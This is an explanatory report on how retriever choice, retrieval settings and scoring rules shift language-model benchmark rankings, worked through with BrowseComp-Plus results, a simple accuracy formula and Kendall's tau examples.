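# How retrievers, context size and prompt settings change language-model benchmark rankings

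## Benchmark rankings and the settings behind them

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers run a language model on the items, and the model's score is usually the share it gets right. A leaderboard ranks models by score. Developers cite leaderboards as evidence of progress, and buyers use them to choose between products. Both assume that the model in third place is better at the task than the model in fourth. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called such tests "a common measurement instrument" but said that consistent practices for AI evaluation are only beginning to emerge.

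A benchmark score depends on the model and on the evaluator's choices about what text the model sees, how it generates its answer and how the answer is scored. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls these choices the "evaluation protocol", which covers the choice of items, the format of prompts, the way the evaluator queries the model and the scoring of outputs. This report calls the evaluator's choices the setting and the software that carries them out the harness. A change of setting can move every model's score without changing the ranking. Two models change places only if the new setting affects their scores differently enough to reverse the gap between them.

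### One question through a retrieval benchmark

The benchmark setting has the most parts in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component, the retriever, picks passages from a collection, and a language model, the reader, answers the question with those passages in its prompt.

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 830 hard questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. One question asks for the title of a research publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three co-authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another of whom holds a PhD. The answer is "The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread". Three pages in the collection provide the evidence: the publication itself, a staff page from the Haldia Institute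 of Technology, and the profile of a researcher with a doctorate from University College Dublin. The collection also includes decoys. To find them, Chen and colleagues had a language model split each question into about seven simpler ones, searched Google for those and kept the results. One decoy for the bread question is a page about the *Journal of Cross-Cultural Psychology*.

In the simplest design, the question is the search query. The retriever ranks the whole collection against it and returns the top k passages, which the harness pastes into a prompt. The template in *RAGGED* (Hsia, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) is very short. It contains an instruction to answer in one short phrase from the context, followed by the k passages, the question, and the word "Answer:". The language model, called the reader, then completes the text. *BERGEN* (2024), a software library for RAG experiments,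 describes the same two steps formally. With the letters changed slightly, a retriever R turns the question x into passages p = R(x), and a model m turns an instruction template i, the question and the passages into a response r = m(i, x, p). The leaderboard ranks only m, while the evaluator picks R and i.

In BrowseComp-Plus, the model writes its own queries and can search any number of times. Each search returns five documents, cut to their first 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). For 13.5% of the questions, this cut removes the answer from every document that contained it. Because each model controls its own searches, two models can read quite different text under the same setting. With the same retriever, OpenAI's GPT-5 searched about 23 times per question, while the open model Qwen3-32B searched less than once.

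The final step is scoring the response. In BrowseComp-Plus, a second language model receives the question, the response and the correct answer, and judges whether the response is correct. Older methods compare the wording of the response with that of the correct answer. Suppose a model answers "The Science of Bread" when the correct answer is a longer title containing those words. Exact match, which requires the full title, gives it 0. The F1 score, which measures how many words the response and the correct answer share, gives it about 0.6. A judge model might accept or reject it. Hsia and colleagues preferred F1 to exact match because models often word a correct answer differently from the reference answer.

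The terms below recur in every study of this subject. The examples use the bread question.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | A standard retriever that scores documents by the words they share with the query, adjusting for how informative each word is and for document length | A search for "assistant professor West Bengal" favours pages containing those words |
| Dense retriever | A retriever that turns query and document into lists of numbers and returns the documents whose numbers lie closest | The same search can find a page that has only "lecturer, Kolkata" |
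| Recall@k | The share of relevant documents among the first k results | One of the three evidence pages in the top five: recall@5 is 1/3 |
| Closed-book | No retrieved passages, k = 0 | The model must name the publication from memory |
| Oracle retrieval | The documents known to hold the evidence, in place of search results | All three evidence pages go straight into the prompt |
| Zero-shot | A prompt without worked examples | Instruction, then the bread question |
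| Few-shot | A prompt with a small number of worked examples (demonstrations) | Three solved questions, then the bread question |

Recall@k is easy to confuse with hit@k, which measures only whether a correct passage appears among the first k results. *Inferential Question Answering* (2026) distinguishes the two. If the top five results contain the bread publication but neither of the two biographical pages, hit@5 is 1 and recall@5 is 1/3.

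A single model's score can vary widely with the retrieval setting. On the same 830 questions, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 3.86% closed-book, 14.58% with BM25, 35.42% with a dense retriever called Qwen3-Embedding-8B, and 93.49% with oracle retrieval. Readers can learn little about GPT-4.1 from any of these figures without knowing the setting. The retriever's name alone does not fully specify that setting. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026), gpt-oss-20b answered 47.6% of questions correctly when a retriever called SPLADE-v3 searched whole documents, and 51.6% when SPLADE-v3 searched shorter passages.

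### When a change of setting can reorder models

Write s(m, c) for the score of model m under setting c. The notation only records that a score has two arguments, though leaderboards tend to print one. (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, split the second argument into five nested stages, from dataset to aggregation.)

Suppose first that a change of setting adds the same amount to every model. Then the score is a sum of two parts, s(m, c) = a(m) + b(c), where a depends only on the model and b only on the setting. Subtract one model's score from another's under the same setting, and b cancels:

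s(A, c) − s(B, c) = a(A) − a(B)

The gap between A and B is the same under every setting, and so is their order. An invented example, with scores in percent:

| Model | Setting c1 | Setting c2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 75 | +15 |
| B | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| C | 40 | 55 | +15 |

For two models to trade places, the change has to help one more than the other. Statisticians call this an interaction between model and setting. The result is a rank reversal:

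s(A, c1) > s(B, c1), but s(A, c2) < s(B, c2)

| Model | Setting c1 | Setting c2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 62 | +2 |
| B | 50 | 70 | +20 |
| C | 40 | 48 | +8 |

B overtakes A here, although the average score rises by only 10 points, compared with 15 in the first table. A starts 10 points ahead, but B gains 18 points more than A. B passes A exactly when B's extra gain is larger than A's original lead, regardless of how much the average rises.

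Both patterns occur in the BrowseComp-Plus results. When Chen and colleagues replaced BM25 with the dense retriever, GPT-5 rose from 55.90% to 70.12%, OpenAI's o3 from 49.28% to 63.49% and its open model gpt-oss-120B from 28.67% to 42.89%. Each gained 14.2 points, so their order did not change. These equal gains do not generalise, since the same swap raised Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9.6 points and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 by 22.4. Gemini led Sonnet 4 by 4.7 points with BM25 but trailed it by 8.1 with the dense retriever.

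A reversal requires an interaction, but an interaction can also narrow or widen the gaps between models without changing their order. In an earlier version of the BrowseComp-Plus paper, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) also gave Qwen3-32B the oracle documents, and it reached 83.25%. GPT-4.1 therefore led Qwen3-32B by 11 points with BM25, by 25 with the dense retriever and by 10 with oracle retrieval, so no single gap describes the difference between the two models. *IRB* (2026), a study of automatically generated factual questions, also found that gaps depended on the setting. Without retrieval, the best model, GPT-5, scored nearly four times as high as the worst, Llama-4-Scout, and retrieved passages narrowed the gap considerably. Even when the order stays the same, narrower gaps make it easier for another change of setting to reverse the ranking.

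In the additive case, b cancels only if both models have the same c. In the first invented table, A beats B under either setting, but B under c2 (65) outscores A under c1 (60). A list that compares those two scores puts the models in the wrong order, even though the table has no interaction. Similarly, in the real scores, GPT-4.1 with the dense retriever (35.42%) scores higher than gpt-oss-120B with BM25 (28.67%), but gpt-oss-120B is well ahead whenever the two share a retriever. The public BrowseComp-Plus leaderboard accordingly lets readers filter by retriever and has a separate table for retrievers tested on their own.

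### Measuring agreement between two rankings

With two models a ranking either flips or it does not. With more, it helps to have a number for how much of the order survived. The usual one is Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of models. A pair is concordant if both settings put the two models in the same order, and discordant if the settings disagree. Then

tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

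Identical rankings give 1, exactly opposite rankings give −1, and 0 means that half the pairs have swapped. Four models from BrowseComp-Plus make a small worked case:

| Model | BM25 | Dense retriever |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.90% (1st) | 70.12% (1st) |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28.67% (2nd) | 42.89% (2nd) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.04% (3rd) | 28.67% (4th) |
| Sonnet 4 | 14.34% (4th) | 36.75% (3rd) |

Four models form six pairs. GPT-5 beats the other three models in both columns, and gpt-oss-120B beats the two below it in both, so five pairs are concordant. The remaining pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4, is discordant, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

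People tend to read tau as they would an ordinary correlation, and this makes middling values look more reassuring than they are. If there are no ties, every pair is either concordant or discordant, so the formula rearranges to

share of swapped pairs = (1 − tau) / 2

A tau of 0.42 means that (1 − 0.42)/2, or about 29 percent, of the pairs have changed order. On a leaderboard of ten models, which has 45 pairs, that is 13 reversals. This conversion works only for tau. In their audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, Berriche and colleagues compared tasks with tau-b, a version of tau that corrects for ties, but used Spearman's rho to compare rankings before and after they standardised the harness. Rho depends on the square of the number of places each model moves, so the rho of 0.42 they found for one benchmark does not imply that 29 percent of pairs changed order.

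Tau also counts every swap equally, however far apart the scores are. If GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Opus 4 replace GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B in the table, five of the six pairs swap and tau drops to −0.67. Two of those swaps are among Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, which score within 1.4 points of one another under both retrievers. The other three come from Gemini 2.5 Pro falling behind all three models, by margins of 6.7 points or more.

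For the same reason, the size of a change in scores doesn't reliably predict whether the ranking will change. The scores of GPT-5, o3 and gpt-oss-120B each changed by fourteen points, but their order stayed the same. GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4 switched places after much smaller changes when Chen and colleagues compared ways of marking the answers. With the dense retriever and a rule that checked whether the response contained the correct answer as a string, GPT-4.1 led by 34.46% to 33.73%. With a language model as judge, Sonnet 4 led by 36.75% to 35.42%. GPT-4.1's score had changed by about one point and Sonnet 4's by about three. GPT-4.1's lead under the string rule amounts to six questions out of 830, so sampling error alone might account for it.

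## How the choice of retriever changes model rankings

A retriever affects a model's score mainly through how often the model has the evidence in front of it. Let r be the share of questions for which the retriever finds the evidence. Let E be the model's accuracy on those questions, and N its accuracy on the rest, where it has to remember or guess. Then, roughly,

accuracy = r × E + (1 − r) × N

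A better retriever raises r, which shifts weight from N to E. Each model gains in proportion to its own E − N, so a better retriever helps some models more than others unless E − N is the same for all of them.

In a hypothetical example, model X scores 0.90 with evidence and 0.20 without it. Model Y is worse at using evidence but can answer more questions without it, and scores 0.80 and 0.45. If the retriever finds the evidence for a fraction r of the questions, their accuracies are 0.20 + 0.70r and 0.45 + 0.35r. The two are equal when r = 0.25/0.35, or about 0.71. X leads when r is higher than that, and Y leads when it is lower.

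Ordinary retrievers fall on both sides of 0.71. Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues (2025), in *Rankify*, a toolkit for retrieval experiments, measured how often at least one of the top five passages contained the answer to a question from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. Using their figures as r gives these scores for the invented models:

| Retriever | r | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
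| BM25 | 0.456 | 51.9% | 61.0% |
| DPR (dense) | 0.678 | 67.4% | 68.7% |
| BGE (dense) | 0.722 | 70.6% | 70.3% |

An evaluator using BM25 would report that Y beats X by nine points, while one using BGE would report that X is slightly ahead.

The formula also shows that no retriever can reverse the order of two models if one has both the higher E and the higher N. The order can change only if one model is better with the evidence and the other is better without it. On obscure material, models may hardly differ without the evidence. *A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations* (Belo, Guimarães and Soares, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B on 60 questions about European Space Agency missions. It answered 56 correctly when the prompt contained the right passage and four random ones, and 3 with no passages. The paper tested only one reader, so this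 result doesn't compare models. But if every model knew as little about the subject, N would be near zero for all of them and the ranking would follow E with any retriever.

BrowseComp-Plus looks like that kind of benchmark, since GPT-4.1 scores only 3.86% closed-book. Its rankings still change with the retriever because the models run their own searches, so r differs from model to model.

### When the model does the searching

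A search agent is a model that writes its own queries and decides when to stop searching. A better retriever may raise r by 10 points for one agent and by 25 for another. Changing the retriever can therefore reorder models in a second way, even when they are equally good at using retrieved text and can answer equally few questions without it.

The BrowseComp-Plus results make the retriever's effect visible because the benchmark has a fixed document collection and lists the evidence for each question. Chen and colleagues began with the 1,266 questions of BrowseComp, an earlier benchmark whose short answers are hard to find on the web. They had OpenAI's o3 search the web for pages supporting each known answer. They dropped 124 questions because o3 supplied no usable evidence and 137 because they could not download a page it cited. Fourteen student annotators then spent over 400 hours checking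 the evidence, after which 830 questions remained. On average, each has 6.1 evidence documents, 2.9 of which contain the answer itself, and about 76 decoys. Removing questions that o3 could not support may favour o3, which is also one of the ranked models, and none of the results test for this.

Chen and colleagues ran ten agents, all on models from 2025, with BM25 and with the dense retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B. In the main experiment, each search returns five shortened documents, and all the agents have the same prompt except Search-R1, which keeps its training prompt. "Evidence found" in the table is the average share of a question's evidence documents that the agent retrieved over its whole run. This is close to r but not identical, since an agent may find half the evidence and still be unable to answer.

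| Agent | Accuracy, BM25 | Accuracy, dense | Gain (points) | Evidence found, BM25 → dense | Searches per question, BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.90% (1st) | 70.12% (1st) | 14.2 | 61.7% → 79.0% | 23.2 |
| o3 | 49.28% (2nd) | 63.49% (2nd) | 14.2 | 56.6% → 73.2% | 25.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28.67% (3rd) | 42.89% (3rd) | 14.2 | 35.5% → 52.6% | 19.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.04% (4th) | 28.67% (8th) | 9.6 | 22.8% → 35.3% | 7.4 |
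| Opus 4 | 15.54% (5th=) | 36.14% (5th) | 20.6 | 23.0% → 50.8% | 11.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.54% (5th=) | 33.01% (7th) | 17.5 | 21.5% → 40.2% | 10.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.58% (7th) | 35.42% (6th) | 20.8 | 16.4% → 36.9% | 10.4 |
| Sonnet 4 | 14.34% (8th) | 36.75% (4th) | 22.4 | 21.3% → 47.3% | 10.0 |
| Search-R1-32B | 3.86% (9th) | 10.36% (9th=) | 6.5 | 2.6% → 10.2% | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.49% (10th) | 10.36% (9th=) | 6.9 | 3.1% → 7.8% | 0.9 |

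Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4 swap fourth and eighth place when the retriever changes. The top three models keep their ranks, and the bottom two remain at the bottom, though they tie with the dense retriever.

Of the 45 pairs of agents, 35 are in the same order under both retrievers and 8 are in the opposite order. Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tie under BM25, and Search-R1 and Qwen3-32B tie under the dense retriever. Kendall's tau is (35 − 8)/45 = 0.60, or 0.61 when corrected for ties.

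That figure depends heavily on which agents are in the table. All eight reversals are among the five in the middle, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to Sonnet 4. Of the ten pairs those five form, one is concordant, eight are discordant and one is tied, which gives a tau of −0.70. The overall tau is higher because it includes many lopsided pairs, such as GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B, where GPT-5 wins with any retriever. For the middle five, the ranking with one retriever is a poor guide to the ranking with the other.

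Four of the eight reversals are weak evidence of a change in ranking because they are among agents that were nearly tied with BM25. Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4 score within 1.2 points of one another with that retriever, a difference of ten questions out of 830. The other four reversals all involve Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is at least 3.5 points ahead of each of these agents with BM25 and at least 4.3 points behind each of them with the other retriever. With either retriever, the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4 is larger than sampling error would readily produce.

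The evidence column suggests that Gemini fell because it gained less than Sonnet 4 from the switch to the dense retriever. With BM25, Gemini found 22.8% of the evidence and Sonnet found 21.3%. The dense retriever raised Gemini's share by 12.5 points and Sonnet's by 26, so Sonnet overtook Gemini in evidence found as well as in accuracy. Gemini also searched less than any other proprietary model, and its average dropped from 7.4 searches per question with BM25 to 6.0 with the dense retriever.

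Accuracy also depends on how well a model reads the evidence it finds. With the dense retriever, Opus 4 found 50.8% of the evidence and GPT-4.1 found 36.9%, but Opus 4's accuracy was barely higher than GPT-4.1's 35.42%. Ranking the two models by evidence found instead of accuracy would therefore make the gap between them much wider.

Gains also vary with how much an agent searches. The three agents that searched about 20 times or more with BM25 each gained 14 points, while those that searched about ten times gained between 17 and 22. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less than 10, and the two that searched fewer than twice gained less than 7. An agent that searches often may be able to make up for a poor retriever by rewording its queries, while one that hardly searches has few chances to benefit from a good one. When the query is the full question, BM25's top five results contain only 1.2% of the evidence,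 compared with 14.5% for the dense retriever. But GPT-5 had found 61.7% of the evidence with BM25 by the end of its searches. Ten agents are too few to establish the pattern, and those that search most are also stronger in other ways.

*SAGE* (2026), a retrieval benchmark for research agents, interprets the same results as a sign that stronger agents are less sensitive to the retriever. This is true in relative terms, since the dense retriever multiplied GPT-5's score by 1.25 and Qwen3-32B's by almost 3. But rankings depend on differences in points, and GPT-5 gained 14.2 points while Qwen3-32B gained only 6.9. The largest difference between any two gains in the table is 15.9 points, between Sonnet 4 and Search-R1, so this change of retriever could not have reversed a lead wider than that. The lead of gpt-oss-120B over Sonnet 4 was close to that limit, at 14.3 points with BM25, and fell to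 6.1 with the dense retriever.

The advantage of dense retrieval is specific to BrowseComp-Plus. In SAGE's own experiments, BM25 consistently beat dense retrievers. SAGE attributes this partly to longer documents, answers that appear later in them, and different queries from the agents. It also notes that in BrowseComp-Plus, BM25 indexes each document in full, while the dense retriever encodes only the first 4,096 tokens. That helps the dense retriever when answers tend to come early. An agent that depends on a dense retriever for a good BrowseComp-Plus score might therefore rank lower on benchmarks where BM25 is stronger.

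### What remains when every model has the evidence

Oracle retrieval sets r to 1, which removes searching from the comparison. When Chen and colleagues tested two models this way, GPT-4.1's lead over Qwen3-32B shrank from 25 points with the dense retriever to 10 (93.49% against 83.25%). For 50 questions, or 6% of the total, the documents did not fit in Qwen3-32B's context window, so up to 6 of the remaining 10 points may reflect this limit more than comprehension.

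GPT-4.1's results also provide a check on the formula, with its closed-book score (3.86%) standing in for N and its oracle score (93.49%) for E. Its score of 14.58% with BM25 implies r = (14.58 − 3.86)/(93.49 − 3.86), or about 0.12, and its score of 35.42% with the dense retriever implies about 0.35. It actually found 16.4% of the evidence documents with BM25 and 36.9% with the dense retriever. The agreement is good, given that r and the share of evidence documents found are not quite the same quantity.

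The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how much of the 25-point gap comes from searching. If Qwen3-32B had obtained the evidence as often as GPT-4.1 did with the dense retriever, for about 35% of questions, it would have scored about 0.35 × 83.25%, or 29%, even if it knew nothing from memory. It scored 10.36%. On this estimate, roughly 19 of the 25 points come from how the models search, and the other 6 from how they read and what they remember. Chen and colleagues also attribute the weakness of open models such as Qwen3-32B to difficulty combining reasoning with the search tool.

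Which model is better therefore depends on how it will be used. An organisation that already has a good search system and only needs a model to read the results has reason to treat the two models as close, but one that wants a model to do its own research does not. Only two models were tested with oracle retrieval, so there is no complete ranking to compare with the other two rankings, and it is unknown whether Gemini 2.5 Pro would return to fourth place.

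Using closed-book accuracy for N is also a simplification. An agent that fails to find the evidence has usually read many other pages, which can mislead it or make it more willing to guess. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reproduces those conditions by removing all the evidence documents from an index of BrowseComp-Plus, so the agent can still search but finds only decoys and irrelevant pages. A search agent's score on such a test would be a better estimate of N than its closed-book score.

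### Agents that search the files directly

In 2026, researchers began to replace retrievers as well as compare them. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a computer terminal and the BrowseComp-Plus documents as ordinary files. The agents searched the files with standard commands such as grep, which prints the lines that match a given piece of text. They had no index or ranked list of results.

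Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 scored 69.0% on the 830 questions with the dense retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 80.0% when it searched the files through a terminal. Li and colleagues report 71.7% for GPT-5 with the same retriever. GPT-5 leads by 2.7 points when both models use the retriever, and Sonnet 4.6 leads by 8.3 points when only it searches the files. The second comparison gives the two models different settings, so it does not show a rank reversal. The study does not show how GPT-5 would have scored with a terminal.

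A smaller model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano, gained more than Sonnet's 11 points. On a sample of 100 questions, it scored 32% with BM25, 45% with the dense retriever and 73% with direct access to the files. The comparison with Sonnet is loose because the sample seems easier than the full benchmark, where nano scored 62.9% with the files on all 830 questions. It is also loose because Sonnet worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, while nano had a much simpler program. If direct access does help small models more, it would narrow the gaps between small and large models that appear when both use a retriever.

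The gains did not come from finding more evidence. On the 100-question sample, nano found at least one document containing the answer for 70% of questions with the files and 74% with the dense retriever. The average share of such documents it found was 28.0% with the files, half the 56.7% it found with the retriever. Sonnet 4.6 answered 176 questions with the files that it missed with the retriever. For 142 of these, the retriever had returned at least one document containing the answer, including 59 for which it had returned all of them. With the files, an agent can search a promising document for an exact name or date and read the lines around it. In the formula, the change mostly affected E.

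This complicates the idea that a retriever only sets r. The tools that come with it affect how well a model uses what it finds, and models differ in how well they handle tools. When Li and colleagues limited nano to reading files and running grep, it scored 61%, and a full set of terminal commands added 12 points. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026), a study of whether BM25 is enough for capable agents, also gives its agents separate tools for searching, reading the results and opening a document, while the agents it compares them with have one tool that returns the top five results. "BM25" therefore refers to a different setup in that study's own runs than in the table above.

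The accuracy of direct search also depends on the size of the collection. When Li and colleagues doubled the collection to 200,000 documents, Sonnet's accuracy on a 100-question sample dropped by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and the agent reached its command limit on 20 questions. An index spares the agent much of this searching. An agent that leads with direct access to a small collection could easily trail on a large one.

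The newer scores are also not strictly comparable with those in the 2025 table. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to judge answers, whereas *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) gives Qwen3-32B as the judge in the official protocol. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 and, because each run is slow and expensive, only 100 of the questions. *AgentIR* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120B scored higher than in the original paper after only an update to the software that runs the model. Neighboring models in the middle of the 2025 ranking are a point or less apart, so these differences are enough to change their order.

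### When every reader gets the same passages

Many benchmarks give every model the same passages instead of letting it search. Then r is the same for all models, so any reversal in the rankings must come from E and N.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide a fairly clean test in *mmRAG*, which combines questions from six datasets covering text, tables and knowledge graphs (databases of facts stored as links between entities). They tested two readers, the large commercial model GLM-4-Plus and the small model Qwen-7B-Instruct, under nine retrieval conditions, with the top three passages in the prompt. The table gives their average scores and the leader on two of the datasets, TAT (financial questions about tables and text) and WebQSP (questions about a knowledge graph).

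| Retrieval | GLM | Qwen | GLM's lead (points) | Leader on TAT | Leader on WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 14.3% | 10.4 | Qwen | GLM |
| BM25 | 29.2% | 21.7% | 7.6 | GLM | GLM |
| Contriever | 25.9% | 18.5% | 7.4 | Qwen | GLM |
| DPR | 20.6% | 12.6% | 8.0 | GLM | GLM |
| BGE | 27.6% | 22.2% | 5.3 | GLM | GLM |
| GTE | 29.5% | 24.8% | 4.7 | Qwen | Qwen |
| BGE, fine-tuned | 34.5% | 31.0% | 3.5 | Qwen | GLM |
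| GTE, fine-tuned | 35.7% | 31.0% | 4.7 | Qwen | Tie |
| Oracle | 41.5% | 37.2% | 4.3 | GLM | Qwen |

GLM leads on average in every row. The formula predicts this because GLM scores higher both without retrieval and with oracle retrieval. Its lead shrinks because Qwen can answer less from memory, so the passages can help it more.

On WebQSP, the lead changes from GLM to Qwen. GLM leads by 24.2% to 8.7% without retrieval, and Qwen leads by 49.8% to 44.4% with oracle retrieval. With these scores, the formula puts the crossing at r of about 0.74. Qwen does match or pass GLM with some of the better retrievers, but the results fit the formula only roughly. Qwen is ahead with ordinary GTE and just behind with fine-tuned BGE, although fine-tuned BGE gives both models much higher scores.

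The model ranking on TAT switches back and forth. Much of this may be noise, because the test set has only about 150 TAT questions and several of the gaps are under two points. The switching does not show up in an average over six datasets.

In Xu and colleagues' results, the formula fails on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. GLM scored 62.4% with no passages and lower under all eight other conditions, including 57.7% with oracle retrieval. The passages apparently led it to replace correct answers with wrong ones, or to word correct answers differently enough to fail the exact-match scoring. Oracle retrieval raised Qwen's score from 40.6% to 50.9%. GLM's lead therefore fell from 22 points to 7, partly because retrieval lowered GLM's score.

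The labour-law benchmark by Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, contains a more dramatic reversal, on shakier evidence. It consists of questions about unemployment insurance in US states, and their experiments use those with a yes-or-no answer. Three readers took the test with no retrieval and with each of four retrievers, which supplied the legal sections behind the five best-matching passages. Accuracy was as follows:

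| Retriever | Gemini 1.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4% | 53.4% | 51.1% |
| E5 (dense) | 48.6% | 64.8% | 62.5% |
| BM25 | 70.5% | 63.5% | 60.3% |
| Google's dense retriever | 71.6% | 67.4% | 64.5% |
| OpenAI's dense retriever | 69.9% | 63.8% | 65.0% |

Gemini ranks first in four rows of the table but last with E5, by 14 points. Its E5 score has a standard error of 4.1 points, compared with 1.2 and 1.4 for the other two models, and an error three times as large usually means about a tenth as many answers. Hariri and Ho's average for E5 also suggests that Gemini gave fewer answers. They report 62.8%, while a plain average of the three models would be 58.6%, so Gemini's answers seem to have been given little weight. The drop is too large to be ordinary sampling error, but if Gemini answered only some of the questions, those may have been harder than the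 rest. The other reversal in the table, between DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini with OpenAI's retriever, involves a difference of only 1.2 points.

Hariri and Ho tested two more readers, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B, only with OpenAI's retriever. They also publish each reader's average score across the retrievers it was tested with, so the averages don't compare all readers under the same conditions. Claude's average F1, which in a yes-or-no test balances missed cases against false alarms, is 68.8%, compared with 67.0% for GPT-4o mini. With OpenAI's retriever, the only one they share, the scores are 68.8% and 68.3%. Most of Claude's lead in the averages therefore comes from including GPT-4o mini's scores with retrievers that Claude wasn't tested with. DeepSeek also leads GPT-4o mini in the averages but trails it when all five readers use OpenAI's retriever. Hariri and Ho note the restriction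 beside their results, but a leaderboard that copies only the averages will omit it.

A ranking can also depend on a single retriever because the evaluator picked the best one before testing any readers. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (Ros, Pov and colleagues, 2026) compared three dense retrievers on 200 questions about Cambodian telecommunications documents. BGE-M3 placed the correct passage among its top three for 28.5% of the questions, compared with 17.5% and 13.5% for the other two. The study then tested all five readers with BGE-M3 alone.

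This is a reasonable way to build a working system, but it weights the comparison of readers oddly. With r at 0.285, more than 70% of each score comes from questions where the correct passage was missing. BGE-M3 returned some passage from the right document for 70% of questions, so the readers often had related text, and they were told to use only the passages they were given. On most questions, the test therefore partly measured how a model handles incomplete material when it is not supposed to fill the gaps from memory. No reader led on every measure. Qwen3.5-9B kept closest to its passages, Qwen3-8B had the highest factual correctness, and SeaLLMs-v3-7B had the best combined score for correctness and similarity to the expected answer. With a retriever that found the right passage for most questions, E would count for more and the order could well be different.

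Conversations make r vary within a single test. In *MTRAG* (Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2025), an IBM benchmark of human-written conversations, even the best systems struggle with later turns, unanswerable questions and questions that make no sense on their own. A follow-up like "and what about the other one?" gives a retriever almost nothing to match, so a system that does not rewrite it will usually miss the evidence. An unanswerable question has no evidence to find, so every retriever has r = 0, and the models that recognise the problem and decline to answer score best. The mix of turns and question types can therefore affect a ranking much as the retriever does.

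### Where the order held

Model rankings often stay the same when the retriever changes. Besides the ten main agents, Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's two open models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works before it answers.

| Model and effort | BM25 | Dense retriever |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, high | 28.67% | 42.89% |
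| gpt-oss-120B, medium | 23.73% | 37.59% |
| gpt-oss-20B, high | 21.08% | 34.58% |
| gpt-oss-20B, medium | 16.39% | 29.88% |
| gpt-oss-120B, low | 9.52% | 24.94% |
| gpt-oss-20B, low | 4.11% | 13.37% |

All 15 pairs keep their order, so tau is 1. Five of the six gains are between 13.5 and 15.4 points, which is close to the additive case. The six are versions of two closely related models, which probably word queries and use the results in similar ways. However, models from the same developer can also change order. Of the eight reversals among the ten main agents, six were between models from different developers, one was between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one was between Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.

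Chen and colleagues tested Search-R1 and Qwen3-32B with five retrievers: BM25, three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, and ReasonIR, a dense retriever trained for questions that need reasoning. Search-R1 scored higher with four of them, and the two models tied when using the largest Qwen3-Embedding. Search-R1's lead never exceeded 1.6 points, so the consistent order is more informative than any single gap.

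Chen and colleagues tested a larger collection with only the same two agents. They added a big sample of educational web pages, bringing the collection to 9,771,311 documents. Their paper describes this as roughly ten times the original size, but it is about 98 times. BM25 improved, probably because a larger collection gives it better estimates of which words are rare, while the dense retrievers got worse as new documents entered their top results. They conclude that the larger collection does not change the ranking of retrievers or agents.

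| Agent | BM25, original | BM25, enlarged | Dense, original | Dense, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1-32B | 3.86% | 4.72% | 10.36% | 8.33% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.49% | 5.42% | 10.36% | 7.11% |

The conclusion that rankings are stable holds for the retrievers, since the dense one stays ahead of BM25 with both agents in the enlarged collection, though by much less. It is harder to accept for the agents. With BM25, Search-R1 leads the other agent by three questions in the original collection and trails it by six in the enlarged one. These differences are too small to be evidence of a real reversal, but a comparison of two nearly equal agents at the bottom of the table cannot establish that the ranking is stable either. The agents whose order was sensitive to the retriever, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Sonnet 4, were not included in this comparison.

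*DeepResearchGym* (2025) tests a larger change, replacing commercial web search with a free search service for research. The service searches a fixed collection, so the same query returns the same documents each time, which live web search cannot guarantee. The systems tested write long reports in answer to complex questions, and a language model grades them. They performed about as well with the free service as with commercial search. The paper also reports that rankings were consistent across its evaluation metrics, such as report quality and faithfulness to the sources, but this does not establish that the systems kept their order when the search engine changed. Some systems could have gained and others lost while overall performance stayed similar. Comparing each system's rank under both search engines would show whether this happened.

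## How the number and length of retrieved passages changes model rankings

Even with a fixed retriever, the evaluator must choose k, the number of passages in each prompt. With a larger k, the prompt includes the evidence for more questions. But it is also longer and contains more passages that lack the answer, some of which look as if they contain it. Models differ in how well they handle the extra text, so two models can swap ranks as k grows.

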